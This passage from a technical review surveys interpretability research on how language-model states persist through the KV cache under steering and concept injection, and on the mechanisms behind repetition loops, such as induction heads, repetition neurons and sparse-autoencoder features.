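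This would be enough because of how attention is calculated. If a token attends to 5,000 tokens that match its query equally well, each gets 0.02% of the attention. If one token's scaled match score is 8 higher than the others', that token gets 37%. An entry can therefore have almost no influence for thousands of tokens, then strongly influence a token whose query matches it. A chatbot could treat a user as upset throughout a long conversation without an "upset" pattern being active between the moments when it matters.

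Sofroniew and colleagues point out that brains cannot look up their earlier activity in this way. A transformer therefore has less need for the persistent firing found in animals.

### Changing the cache and leaving the text alone

Research on whether models can report their own internal states produced a method for changing past activations while keeping the words the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

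In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to test the cache. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, and wrote both sides of the first turn of a conversation in advance. As the model computed the cache for this turn, they added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, asked about an injected concept in a second message, and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". The text was identical with and without the injection, and the vector was absent while the model processed the question, so any difference in that probability had to come through the cache.

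When the researchers asked the question alone, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how the model might gain access to such information, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The cache also preserved information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its predictions from a layer near the top. With the most favourable of 24 combinations of wording and background document, the predictions were correct 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17.

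Disturbing a model might simply make it more willing to say yes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections changed the answers to straightforward factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, and that random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the question about injection. However, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the apparent detection may reflect uncertainty. The identification of particular concepts is better evidence, because a general bias towards "yes" could not produce it.

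Two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed similar effects, although the document that helped the Qwen models lowered Llama's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

The experiment makes the comparison needed to support any claim of hysteresis in a language model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that the effects of the injection persist. They dispute whether the model recognises them, because an injection could make a concept more likely in the answer without the model noticing anything unusual. The effect is evidence that states carry over whether or not the model recognises it.

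In their own experiments with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, Lederman and Mahowald compared concept injection that continued while the model wrote its answer with injection that stopped at the end of the user's question. The model claimed to detect an injection about equally often in both cases. But when the injection was in layers 50 to 90, stopping it made the model mention the right concept much less often. Stopping made no significant difference for layers 20 to 40.

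Lederman and Mahowald infer that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate processes. When Qwen detected something but named the wrong concept, about 75% of its guesses were "apple", whichever concept they had injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that different circuits in different layers handle detection and naming.

A simpler explanation for the difference between early and late layers may be the number of layers whose cached keys and values the injection changes. A vector added at layer 80 changes them only above layer 80, where few layers remain, while one added at layer 30 changes them through most of the stack. Stopping a late injection would therefore remove most of its influence, but much more would remain after an early one.

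Part of what survived the end of the injection could be a tendency to agree with strange suggestions, rather than detection. At many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In one setting that Lederman and Mahowald considered reliable, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. A tendency to agree would still have reached the answer through the cache.

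Images can also have this effect, not just injected vectors. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* that the influence of an earlier image followed the cache when the text of the conversation stayed the same.

### One edit to the cache

Steering usually adds a vector at every token the model writes. Each steered token also leaves altered keys and values in the cache, so the vectors added at earlier tokens affect the next token along with its own. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) argues that these effects can compound across layers and tokens until the text deteriorates. The paper proposes editing the cache just once instead, after the model has read the question and before it starts to answer.

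They wanted small models to reason step by step. To find the right edit, they wrote pairs of prompts with the same worked examples, except that one prompt included the reasoning and the other gave only the answers. For each layer, they averaged the differences between the pairs in the last token's keys and values, which gave the steering vectors S_K and S_V. They then changed the stored key and value of one token in a new prompt:

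K* = K + c_K S_K

V* = V + c_V S_V

The coefficients c_K and c_V set the strength of the edit. The model never recomputes a stored entry, so the edit in one layer cannot amplify the edit in the next. The same edit can therefore go into every layer at once.

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning problems. When the models always chose the most probable token, the edit improved accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations. For example, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on mathematical word problems. With random sampling, the edit improved accuracy in only 14 combinations.

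These gains suggest that one change to the cache can affect a whole answer, and Zhu and Zhu similarly find that steering a single token is sometimes enough. But the gains do not show that the edited cache keeps influencing the model throughout the answer. It may matter only for the opening words, with the text sustaining the style afterwards. For example, if the edit leads the model to begin with "First, calculate the total cost", that sentence already makes a second step more likely.

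### When steering continues for many turns

If a program steers every reply and keeps the cache, altered entries accumulate over the conversation. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered the model towards five concepts, including islands and mathematical operations, and another language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and was fluent.

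CAA, a standard method, steers with the difference between average activations on examples with and without the concept. RepE uses the direction along which these examples differ most. CCS, which Xenos and colleagues propose, filters out directions that the concept shares with others, such as directions for topic or writing style. The table compares averages over the first three turns with averages over the last three.

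| Method | Replies expressing the concept | Fluent replies |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% |
| Written instruction, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% |
| No instruction or steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% |

Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline of CAA to repetition loops and describe the weaker methods as degrading when the cache persists. This explanation is plausible, but earlier clumsy or repetitive replies also stayed in the text, where they could encourage more of the same, and the steering continued at every turn. One could isolate the cache's effect by rebuilding the cache from the same text without steering before each new reply, then comparing the results with those from the persistent cache.

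The table gives some reason to doubt that altered cache entries alone can cause a collapse. CCS also left altered entries in the cache for 20 turns, and most of its replies remained fluent. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the vector's content and strength. CAA and RepE already produced many poor replies in the first turns.

There is also little sign that the concept amplifies itself. With CAA, the share of replies expressing the concept barely changed over the conversation, while fluency fell sharply. The judge's scale was coarse, though, so it could have missed some growth within individual replies.

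### A stored record and a pattern that renews itself

The experiments with fixed text show that past activations can influence later answers independently of the words. This is a kind of memory, but a cached key or value lasts without feedback, unlike the state in the tanh map, which needs feedback to sustain itself.

Deleting the altered entries from the cache may not be enough to distinguish a stored record from a self-sustaining pattern. A record should disappear with its entry, while a self-sustaining pattern should continue in the activations of newer tokens. But tokens that have read the altered entries may already have stored some of that information in their own keys and values. The influence could then outlast the deletion for a while, although by Mozer and colleagues' argument such copying ends at the top of the stack. A better test would follow the effect over many tokens after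 the deletion to see whether it holds its strength or fades.

The results from *Latent Introspection* fit a stored record better. The injected concept had almost no effect on the answer to the plain question, but a large effect when the prompt gave the model a reason to look for it. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the answers understate what was active inside the model, since the signal was much stronger in the layers just below the output and then faded. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked about the concept in the next turn, so their experiment does not show how long it would have stayed readable, or whether the model would have returned to it without a question.

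## Does a pattern last once the push that started it is removed?

After steering stops, the text that the model wrote under steering is still in its context, and the keys and values that it computed are still in the cache. Suppose a steering vector pushes a model towards gloom for 50 tokens and is then removed. If the model's writing stays gloomy, the model may be responding to the gloomy text, reading cache entries that the vector altered, or running a pattern that now sustains itself. Removing the vector alone can show that the effect persists, but not which of these causes it.

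### Varying the text and the cache separately

A four-way comparison can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the cache. The model writes one text without steering and another under steering. The experimenter then computes the cache for each text with and without the steering vector.

| | Cache computed without steering | Cache computed with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ordinary behaviour | Effect of the cache alone |
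| Altered text | Effect of the text alone | Usual aftermath of steering |

A cache is computed from particular tokens, so an experimenter can't simply move it from one text to another. The experimenter can test the altered text alone by pasting it into a fresh run without steering. To test the altered cache alone, the experimenter has the model read the original text with the steering vector on, then switches the vector off. All measurements are taken after the steering has stopped.

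Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of ordinary runs and in 90% of runs after steering. If the altered text alone produces it 88% of the time and the altered cache alone 6%, the model is responding to the text it wrote, and rebuilding the cache would not stop the behaviour. The reverse result would mean that the stored activations cause it. If each alone produces the behaviour about 90% of the time, either is enough, and removing only one could wrongly suggest that it had no effect. If neither alone raises the rate above 5%, the behaviour needs both, perhaps because the altered cache entries matter only when the altered text leads the model to attend to them.

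The altered cache is hard to test on its own for long, because once it changes one generated word, the text has changed too. An experimenter can avoid this by supplying fixed text or by measuring only next-token probabilities, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with injected concepts. Even then, an effect of the cache could come from a passive record rather than a pattern that renews itself. No experiment below fills all four cells for one behaviour, but several fill two or three.

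### Steering a single token

In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu tested how brief steering can be. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a vector to the last token of the prompt, and sometimes to the first few tokens of the reply, and then stops. They tested it on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks concerned refusal of harmful requests, sentiment and politeness. The other two required the final answer to a math problem to appear either in a box or in plain text.

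Steering only one or five tokens often produced much of the same behaviour as steering every token, and it reduced the model's accuracy on other questions less. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a dangerous request, and the model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering every token gave stronger control in some cases.

The text already written could easily account for the refusal, since a reply that begins with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse. The formatting tasks are harder to explain this way, because the model reasons through the problem first and the required format appears only at the end, long after the steering has stopped. The reasoning might contain cues about the format, but the altered entry for the last prompt token also stays in the cache, and the model could attend to it when writing the answer.

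Zhu and Zhu show mathematically how such an entry could work. They prove that, for a single attention head with the surrounding vectors held fixed, a suitable change to one token's vector can have exactly the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. The change works by altering the token's key and value, so a steered token could act like an extra, invisible instruction. The proof covers only one head in one layer and does not establish that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

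They also worked out how much stronger a brief push must be to replace a longer one. Adding a vector at strength λ to several tokens has nearly the same effect on one head as adding it to a single token at strength

β = λ × (total attention to the steered tokens) / (attention to the single token)

as long as the vector barely changes the attention weights. If five steered tokens receive equal attention, a single token needs five times the strength. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, this formula gave the best match of the strengths they tried. It also affects how to read the main results. When Zhu and Zhu varied the length of steering in this model, they chose the best strength separately for each length. A one-token push that works as well as a long one may simply be a harder push.

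Zhu and Zhu tested two of the four conditions in the comparison, ordinary behaviour and the usual aftermath of steering. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect carried by the generated text.

### Releasing a single neuron

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, came closer to separating the two. Each neuron in an MLP adds some multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream, so an experimenter can imitate or exaggerate the neuron's activity by adding more of that direction. Liu studied a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B that can make the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add, and one in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B that can make the model answer English questions in Chinese.

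The size of the push matters a great deal. Let g be the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual vector it joins. The two are usually almost at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between their sum and the neuron's direction is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The arithmetic switch appeared at a cosine of about 0.3, and the output broke down near 0.84. The push therefore had to be between about 0.3 and 1.5 times as long as the vector it was added to. This is a large change for one neuron to make, but when Liu pushed ten random neurons in each of the two layers by comparable amounts, none produced the same switch.

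The two behaviours also took different times to appear. Pushing the language neuron within its working range changed the first token of the reply, except near the weakest push that still worked, where the change took up to 96 tokens. Multiplication did not appear within the first six tokens at any of 13 strengths, and usually took eight.

When Liu stopped the push, the arithmetic switch mostly reverted, with multiplication remaining in 8–33% of cases, while the language switch remained in 83–100%. The Chinese text already written could explain why the language switch lasted, without a self-sustaining internal pattern. When Liu supplied the opening of a Chinese reply without pushing the neuron, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 when the opening came from an ordinary reply.

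The altered text alone therefore reproduced the language switch about as often as the switch had persisted after the push stopped. The text can thus explain most of the persistence without a hidden state, although an altered cache might also have been enough by itself. Testing the original text with an altered cache would settle this, but Liu did not do so. The arithmetic case gives some reason to doubt that the cache would be enough, because the behaviour mostly disappeared after the push stopped even though the altered cache entries remained.

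Liu attributes the persistence to "in-context momentum" rather than a state that the neuron holds. The two cases probably differ because one kind of text makes more of the same likelier than the other does. A sentence of Chinese is most likely to be followed by more Chinese, but after a wrong multiplication, the prompt still contains a plus sign, which indicates addition.

### Taking the vector back out

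An experimenter can also remove a push before the model has written anything. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later layer of the same forward pass. This left in place whatever the layers in between had computed in response to the vector. If those layers had turned the push into a representation of their own, the push's effect should have survived the subtraction.

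They used function vectors, which can make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. To build one, they gave the model ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. They found the attention heads that contributed most to correct answers and averaged their outputs over 45 such prompts. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it processed prompts with shuffled examples, in which "dog" might appear with "gato". The vector shifted the model towards the correct answer even though the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

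Shih and colleagues built eight vectors for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, covering four word tasks. Seven vectors in each model had a clear effect. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless they did so late in the network. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and 18–25 of 32 in Llama. By then, unrelated vectors of matched size had also begun to affect the answers, so the surviving effect may not reflect a representation of the task.

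The vector seems to work by staying in the residual stream, where it remains an input to later layers. However, the subtraction could hide a surviving effect. If intermediate layers had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the model in the opposite direction.

The vectors were also far larger than any change the model makes itself. In the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. For comparison, the researchers replaced the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at every remaining layer, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. The table gives other interventions' effects on the answer as a share of this replacement's effect.

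| Intervention | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at every remaining layer | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation at one layer | 1% | −2% |
| Function vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 1% | 2% |

If a task state is self-sustaining, putting the model into that state should start it. Inserting the model's own activation from the correct prompt at one layer had almost no effect, probably because later layers still drew on the shuffled examples. The test covered only the final token and one layer per model, so it does not rule out a self-sustaining state that spans several tokens.

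Further tests weaken the case that the vector switches on a task. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same size worked as well or slightly better, including one for a different task, though a random vector had less effect. Llama responded only to the vector for the task being tested. In another test, the researchers gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, both models usually followed the swap. The effect of steering did not reverse when the labels were swapped, so the vector was not acting as a general signal for the correct answer.

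### Changing a state but not the word

In the same study, a different kind of edit did carry forward. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, while the rest, a single bit, also depends on their order, so the model must keep track of the order to get it right. The rules came from two mathematical groups of eight elements, Q8 and D8.

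Suppose the text gives the order bit as 1 and the next move flips it, so the correct next value is 0. The researchers changed the activations at the token for the current bit so that they represented 0, while the text still showed 1. A model that relies on the text should write 0 next, but a model that relies on the edited activations should flip 0 and write 1.

The edit changed at most 16 of 3,584 dimensions at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The next value followed the edited state in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and 91% under the D8 rules, compared with about 2% for equally small edits in random directions. Mistral-7B, trained in the same way, followed the edit in 93% and 94% of cases.

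To test whether the edit changed the state or just forced a particular answer, the researchers kept the edit the same and varied the next move. The predicted value changed with the move. They also copied in activations from a case where the state had led to a different next value. The model applied the current move rather than repeating the old result 80% of the time under Q8 and 90% under D8. Models trained to give only the final state didn't use the edited value at all, so practice in writing the intermediate states seems to have created this internal register.

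The edited value reached the next step through attention. Under the Q8 rules, blocking one attention connection at layer 22, from the position where the model predicts the next bit back to the current bit, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Blocking a similar connection to the other part of the state removed almost none of it. Under D8, the best single connection accounted for only 24% of the effect, and a set of four accounted for about 69%.

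This experiment keeps the original text but alters the internal record, which clearly affects what the model writes later. To see how long the effect lasted, the researchers let Qwen write its own sequence of states and edited the activations at one of them. They kept only the runs that had been correct up to that point, 46% under Q8 and 77% under D8. Under D8, the next value followed the edit 90% of the time, later values stayed on the edited path about 86% of the time, and the final answer matched the edit 85% of the time. The effect was weaker under Q8, where the next value followed the edit 66% of the time and the final answer matched it 72% of the time.

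The edited token stayed the same throughout, but the text after it changed. Once the model had written a next value based on the edited state, it could read that value and calculate all the later states from the text. The edit therefore had to last only one step without appearing in the text, and the later persistence does not require the activation pattern to renew itself.

The contrast with the function vectors is also less direct than it looks, because Shih and colleagues subtracted the function vectors later in the same pass but left the register edit in place for later layers and tokens to read. They mainly established a difference in how the model used the change. The register held a value that the model had learned to read and update, so a small edit was enough. A function vector they built for the Q8 task produced the intended next value in 64% of cases, but only 6–13% of its energy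 (its squared length) lay in the register's directions, so it gave similar answers without writing directly to the register they had found.

### Disturbances that wait for a word

Adding random disturbances is another way to test what lasts when the text doesn't change. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) compared pairs of runs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They made random changes to the prompt's vectors before the first layer, and these changes were about as small as the rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic. The model always chose the most probable token, so the runs in a pair could differ only because of the disturbance.

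In about 90% of the pairs, both runs wrote the same words at first, and the difference between their hidden states remained small and sometimes shrank. Then the disturbance changed which token ranked highest. This can happen when two candidates are almost tied, say at 30.1% and 30.0%, because a tiny change in the activations can reverse their order. The two runs then had different words in their contexts, and their hidden states quickly moved apart.

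Jaca and colleagues interpret the separation as a sign of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. However, the distance between hidden states increased in jumps rather than growing smoothly and exponentially, which made the usual measure of chaos unreliable. The amplification came largely from the choice of a token, which turns a negligible numerical difference into a different word.

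Limiting how far back each token could attend worked much like a removal test. When tokens could attend only to themselves, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they did not separate during the test, because the disturbance left the first few new words unchanged, and once identical new words had filled the window, the model could no longer attend to the disturbed prompt. With long windows, the prompt stayed in view and the runs eventually separated.

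The intermediate windows are a useful test because the new tokens had attended to the disturbed prompt before it left the window. Whatever those tokens stored and passed on never became strong enough to change a word. This fits a stored record better than a self-renewing pattern.

A random disturbance may behave differently from a meaningful pattern, though. The layers seem to damp some directions more than others, so a concept might persist where noise fades. Jaca and colleagues also followed whole runs in only one small model. Irrgang similarly found that, in small transformers that write one character at a time, differences stopped accumulating when the generated characters no longer fed back into the model.

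### Leaving while the push continues

A model can also abandon a steered behaviour while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain ordinary subjects while steering every generated token towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked about probability and steered the model towards body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer, although this included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

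This is a hard test of whether a model can leave a state, because the vector and the accumulated text both push the model to stay in it. Another language model divided each response into attempts and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the strength of each vector so that first attempts would average about 30. Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families improved their answers in fewer than 1%. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any gradual return to the subject. The program also penalised repeated words during generation, so the results are a poor guide to how easily a model escapes a repetition loop.

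Steering caused the restarts. The researchers found none in 7,892 responses without it. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced restarts at a rate of 3.6%, similar to the rate for directions from sparse autoencoders, so the effect is not specific to those directions.

To test whether the model was detecting the altered activations or noticing its own irrelevant text, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses into fresh runs without steering, which combined altered text with an ordinary cache. The model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a comparison group with steering still on, it restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The comparison group excluded prompts on which the model had corrected itself early, which may exaggerate the difference in restart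 rates. Still, the off-topic text was enough to trigger some restarts, and continued steering made corrections less successful.

The text may also help the model stay on the subject after it restarts. The researchers compared three kinds of steered writing across 447 episodes of recovery, using a simpler score for relevance. Steered writing scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's own correction, and 54.5 after the model's actual correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

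McKenzie and colleagues leave open what explains the rest. The model's own correction may be more helpful context than a generic passage, or correcting itself may engage other internal mechanisms. Selection could also contribute. They define recovery as a restart that improved the answer, so the actual corrections were probably ones that had already gone well, while the continuations of the comparison passages were not selected this way.

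Some evidence suggests that particular internal features contribute to restarts. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between responses paired with their own questions and responses shuffled among the questions. Switching off all 26 during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. On 20 new questions, switching off the selected features cut recoveries by 30–45%. However, about half of these features were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text. Switching off only the features that were more active in off-topic text had about the same effect as switching off only those that were more active in on-topic text, so the set is not simply a detector of off-topic text.

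## Which parts of a model keep a repetition loop going?

Repeated text usually makes a model repeat more, whereas off-topic text sometimes prompts it to correct itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each copy of a phrase made GPT-2 more likely to write it again. This positive feedback loop, as they call it, held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. They also had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents by always choosing the most probable token. Its text scored 73.66% on their measure of repetition, compared with 0.28% for text written by people.

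### Each copy makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this feedback in a 750-million-parameter transformer they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They pasted 100 more copies of a sentence after it and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

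A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising as the copies accumulated, then levelled off. The random strings showed the same effect, so the repeated text does not have to make sense. Probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. A model that always picks the most probable token tends to write such sentences, which makes it especially prone to repeating its own text.

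When the model samples at random, the maximum probability that repeated tokens reach affects how long the loop lasts. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the model completes another copy 35% of the time. At 0.99, it does so 90% of the time and writes about nine more copies on average before it deviates. At 0.999, the average rises to about 99 copies.

This experiment tests the altered text alone in the four-way comparison of text and cache. Xu and colleagues supplied the copies without changing the model's activations, so the repeated text was enough to produce the feedback without an earlier intervention to start a pattern inside the model.

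Training can weaken the feedback without any change to the architecture. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on repeated sentences, using a penalty for each token of

−log(1 − |p(n) − λ p(n−1)|)

Here p(n) is the token's probability in copy n, and the penalty is smallest when p(n) equals λ times p(n−1). With λ at 0.5, a probability of 0.8 should fall to 0.4 in the next copy and 0.2 in the one after. The training greatly reduced self-reinforcement, but when the training examples were at most 150 tokens long, the probabilities gradually rose again in longer repetitions.

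*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) traces repetition loops to the training data. It found that models loop more when their training text contains more repetition, and that blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training greatly reduces loops. These results suggest that models learn to continue repetition.

### How a model copies a phrase

Each attention step consists of several heads, which perform the attention calculation side by side with different learned matrices. An induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues described such heads in small, simplified transformers. Suppose the text so far is "I love oranges. I love". The copying takes two heads in different layers:

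1. When the model processes "oranges", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it. This head adds the information "the previous token was *love*" to the vector for "oranges".
2. At the second "love", the induction head computes a query that matches tokens preceded by "love". The key for "oranges" now contains that information, so "oranges" receives much of the attention.
3. The value for "oranges" identifies the word itself. The induction head adds this value to the vector for the second "love", which raises the score of "oranges" as the next token.

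After the model writes "oranges", the head attends in the same way to the full stop that followed the first "oranges". Its attention moves forward through the old copy one token at a time as the model writes the new one.

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) reports that induction-like attention in GPT-2 Small appears abruptly at layer 6 and continues through layer 12, the last. When the model read a passage for the third time, the heads attended to the matching places in both earlier copies.

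This gives a simple explanation for the rise and the ceiling. Imagine that the context holds 100 unrelated tokens followed by n copies of a four-token sentence. In each copy, one token matches the induction head's query, with a scaled score 4 higher than every other token's. The share of attention on the matching tokens is then

n e⁴ / (n e⁴ + 3n + 100)

| Copies in the context | Attention on the matching tokens |
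|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 50 | 92% |
| Limit | 95% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the curve has the shape that Xu and colleagues measured. It rises because the text contains more places to copy from, and nothing in the calculation feeds back into itself. So a signal that grows with each repetition is not, on its own, evidence of an internal pattern that amplifies itself.

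Real induction heads can match on more than one preceding token. Saanum (2025) studied five of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B on sequences where the same token had several different successors. The heads generally used the preceding context to attend to the right successor and ignore the others. This may help a looping model repeat a long sentence in which a word such as "the" occurs several times.

Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model needs such copying by training models with an objective that ignored tokens an induction head could predict (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*). This cut word-for-word copying by 66%, according to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The models still beat an ordinary one on 13 of 21 tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt. These results support the link between induction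 heads and copying, but they do not establish how many endless loops depend on those heads.

### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for individual MLP neurons that become more active in a loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, three English and one Japanese. A text qualified if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. For each neuron, they calculated

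Δ = average activation in the 30 tokens after repetition began − average activation in the 30 tokens before

Only a few neurons had a large Δ. In Gemma-2B, the top four became steadily more active as the repetition continued. In every model, the last layer held the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that middle-layer neurons detect repetition and last-layer neurons drive the copying.

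To test whether repetition neurons cause loops, researchers set them to zero from the point where a text had begun to repeat. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. In one case, Gemma had been listing parts of a home and kept repeating "The driveway?". With 600 repetition neurons switched off, it stopped listing and began an ordinary paragraph. Most loops continued, so these neurons are at most part of the cause.

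Hiraoka and Inui also added 1.0 to the neurons' activations in texts that had not looped, starting at the 51st token. More of the texts then became repetitive. Activating random neurons also produced many loops, although fewer, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

In one of the induced loops, Gemma was writing about kitchen sink drains when the push began. It finished its sentence, then repeated sentences it had written before the push. This suggests that the neurons strengthened a general tendency to copy, while the existing text determined what the model copied.

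The relation between these neurons and induction heads is only partly clear. In Gemma, both were concentrated in some of the same layers, but layer 14 had the most induction heads and layer 18 had the most repetition neurons. In Pythia and Llama, the layers did not match strongly. Zhang and colleagues cite later causal tests in which repetition neurons often acted downstream of induction heads, responding to the copying signal from those heads.

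### Features for repetition

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features linked to repetition in Alibaba's Qwen models. They collected responses that had fallen into endless repetition and compared each repeated token's features at its first and last occurrence, so the word itself could not explain the difference. One of the features they found this way rose sharply around the start of the repetition in a looping response from Qwen3-8B and stayed high. It remained near zero in a response without repetition.

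Amplifying the feature made normal responses more repetitive, and suppressing it reduced repetition in responses prone to loops. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, got similar results in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, was the most sensitive to amplification. Deactivating the features reduced repetition most on prompts that already tended to produce it.

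Deng and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that the features involved in harmful repetition were also highly active during harmless repetition, when Qwen repeated a user's question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. In the multiple-choice example, Qwen wrote out an option, discussed it and went on to the next, so high activation of these features is not enough to trap the model. They seem to represent repetition in general, and something else must determine whether the model stops.

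The features also help with useful copying, so the researchers did not train Qwen to suppress them. Instead, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. For each question, they added one answer written with the repetition feature amplified, as an example of what to avoid. In all three models they tested, the largest with 30 billion parameters, this reduced endless repetition much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The loops that the feature induced were evidently similar enough to natural ones that learning to avoid them reduced natural loops too.

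### Two ways to repeat

Loops that look alike may have different causes. Zhang and colleagues report evidence that some loops depend on copying circuits, while in others attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. Their 2025 experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some prompts were ordinary text, after which the model fell into a loop by itself. Others contained a repeated sequence for the model to copy.

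| | Loops after ordinary text | Loops after a prompt that calls for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Spread across many heads, with much of it on uninformative tokens | Concentrated in a few specialised heads |
| Development in training | Appear early, with no clear circuit | Heads specialise gradually |
| Confidence in the next token | High from the first repetitions | Low at first, then jumps around the second |
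| Effect of random sampling | The repeated words often change | The repeated words mostly stay the same |

The loops after ordinary text may be a fallback for when the model gets no useful information from the context. This fits work that Zhang and colleagues cite, in which growing uncertainty led models from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate text, and finally to word-for-word repetition. A line break carries almost no information about the subject, so attending to it gives the model little to continue with.

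The evidence for a separate fallback mechanism is weaker than the evidence for copying circuits. Models may attend to line breaks only because no other token is more relevant, and attention patterns alone do not show what caused the next token. The two kinds of loop also overlap. The smallest Pythia model relied on the same two heads in both, and in the larger models the differences seemed to narrow after several repetitions. Uncertainty may start a loop, and induction heads may then keep it going by copying the repeated text.

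### Does any part stay active by itself?

An induction head computes a new query at every token and attends to a different part of the earlier copy each time. Only the cached keys and values it reads persist between tokens, so the head has no activity of its own to maintain.

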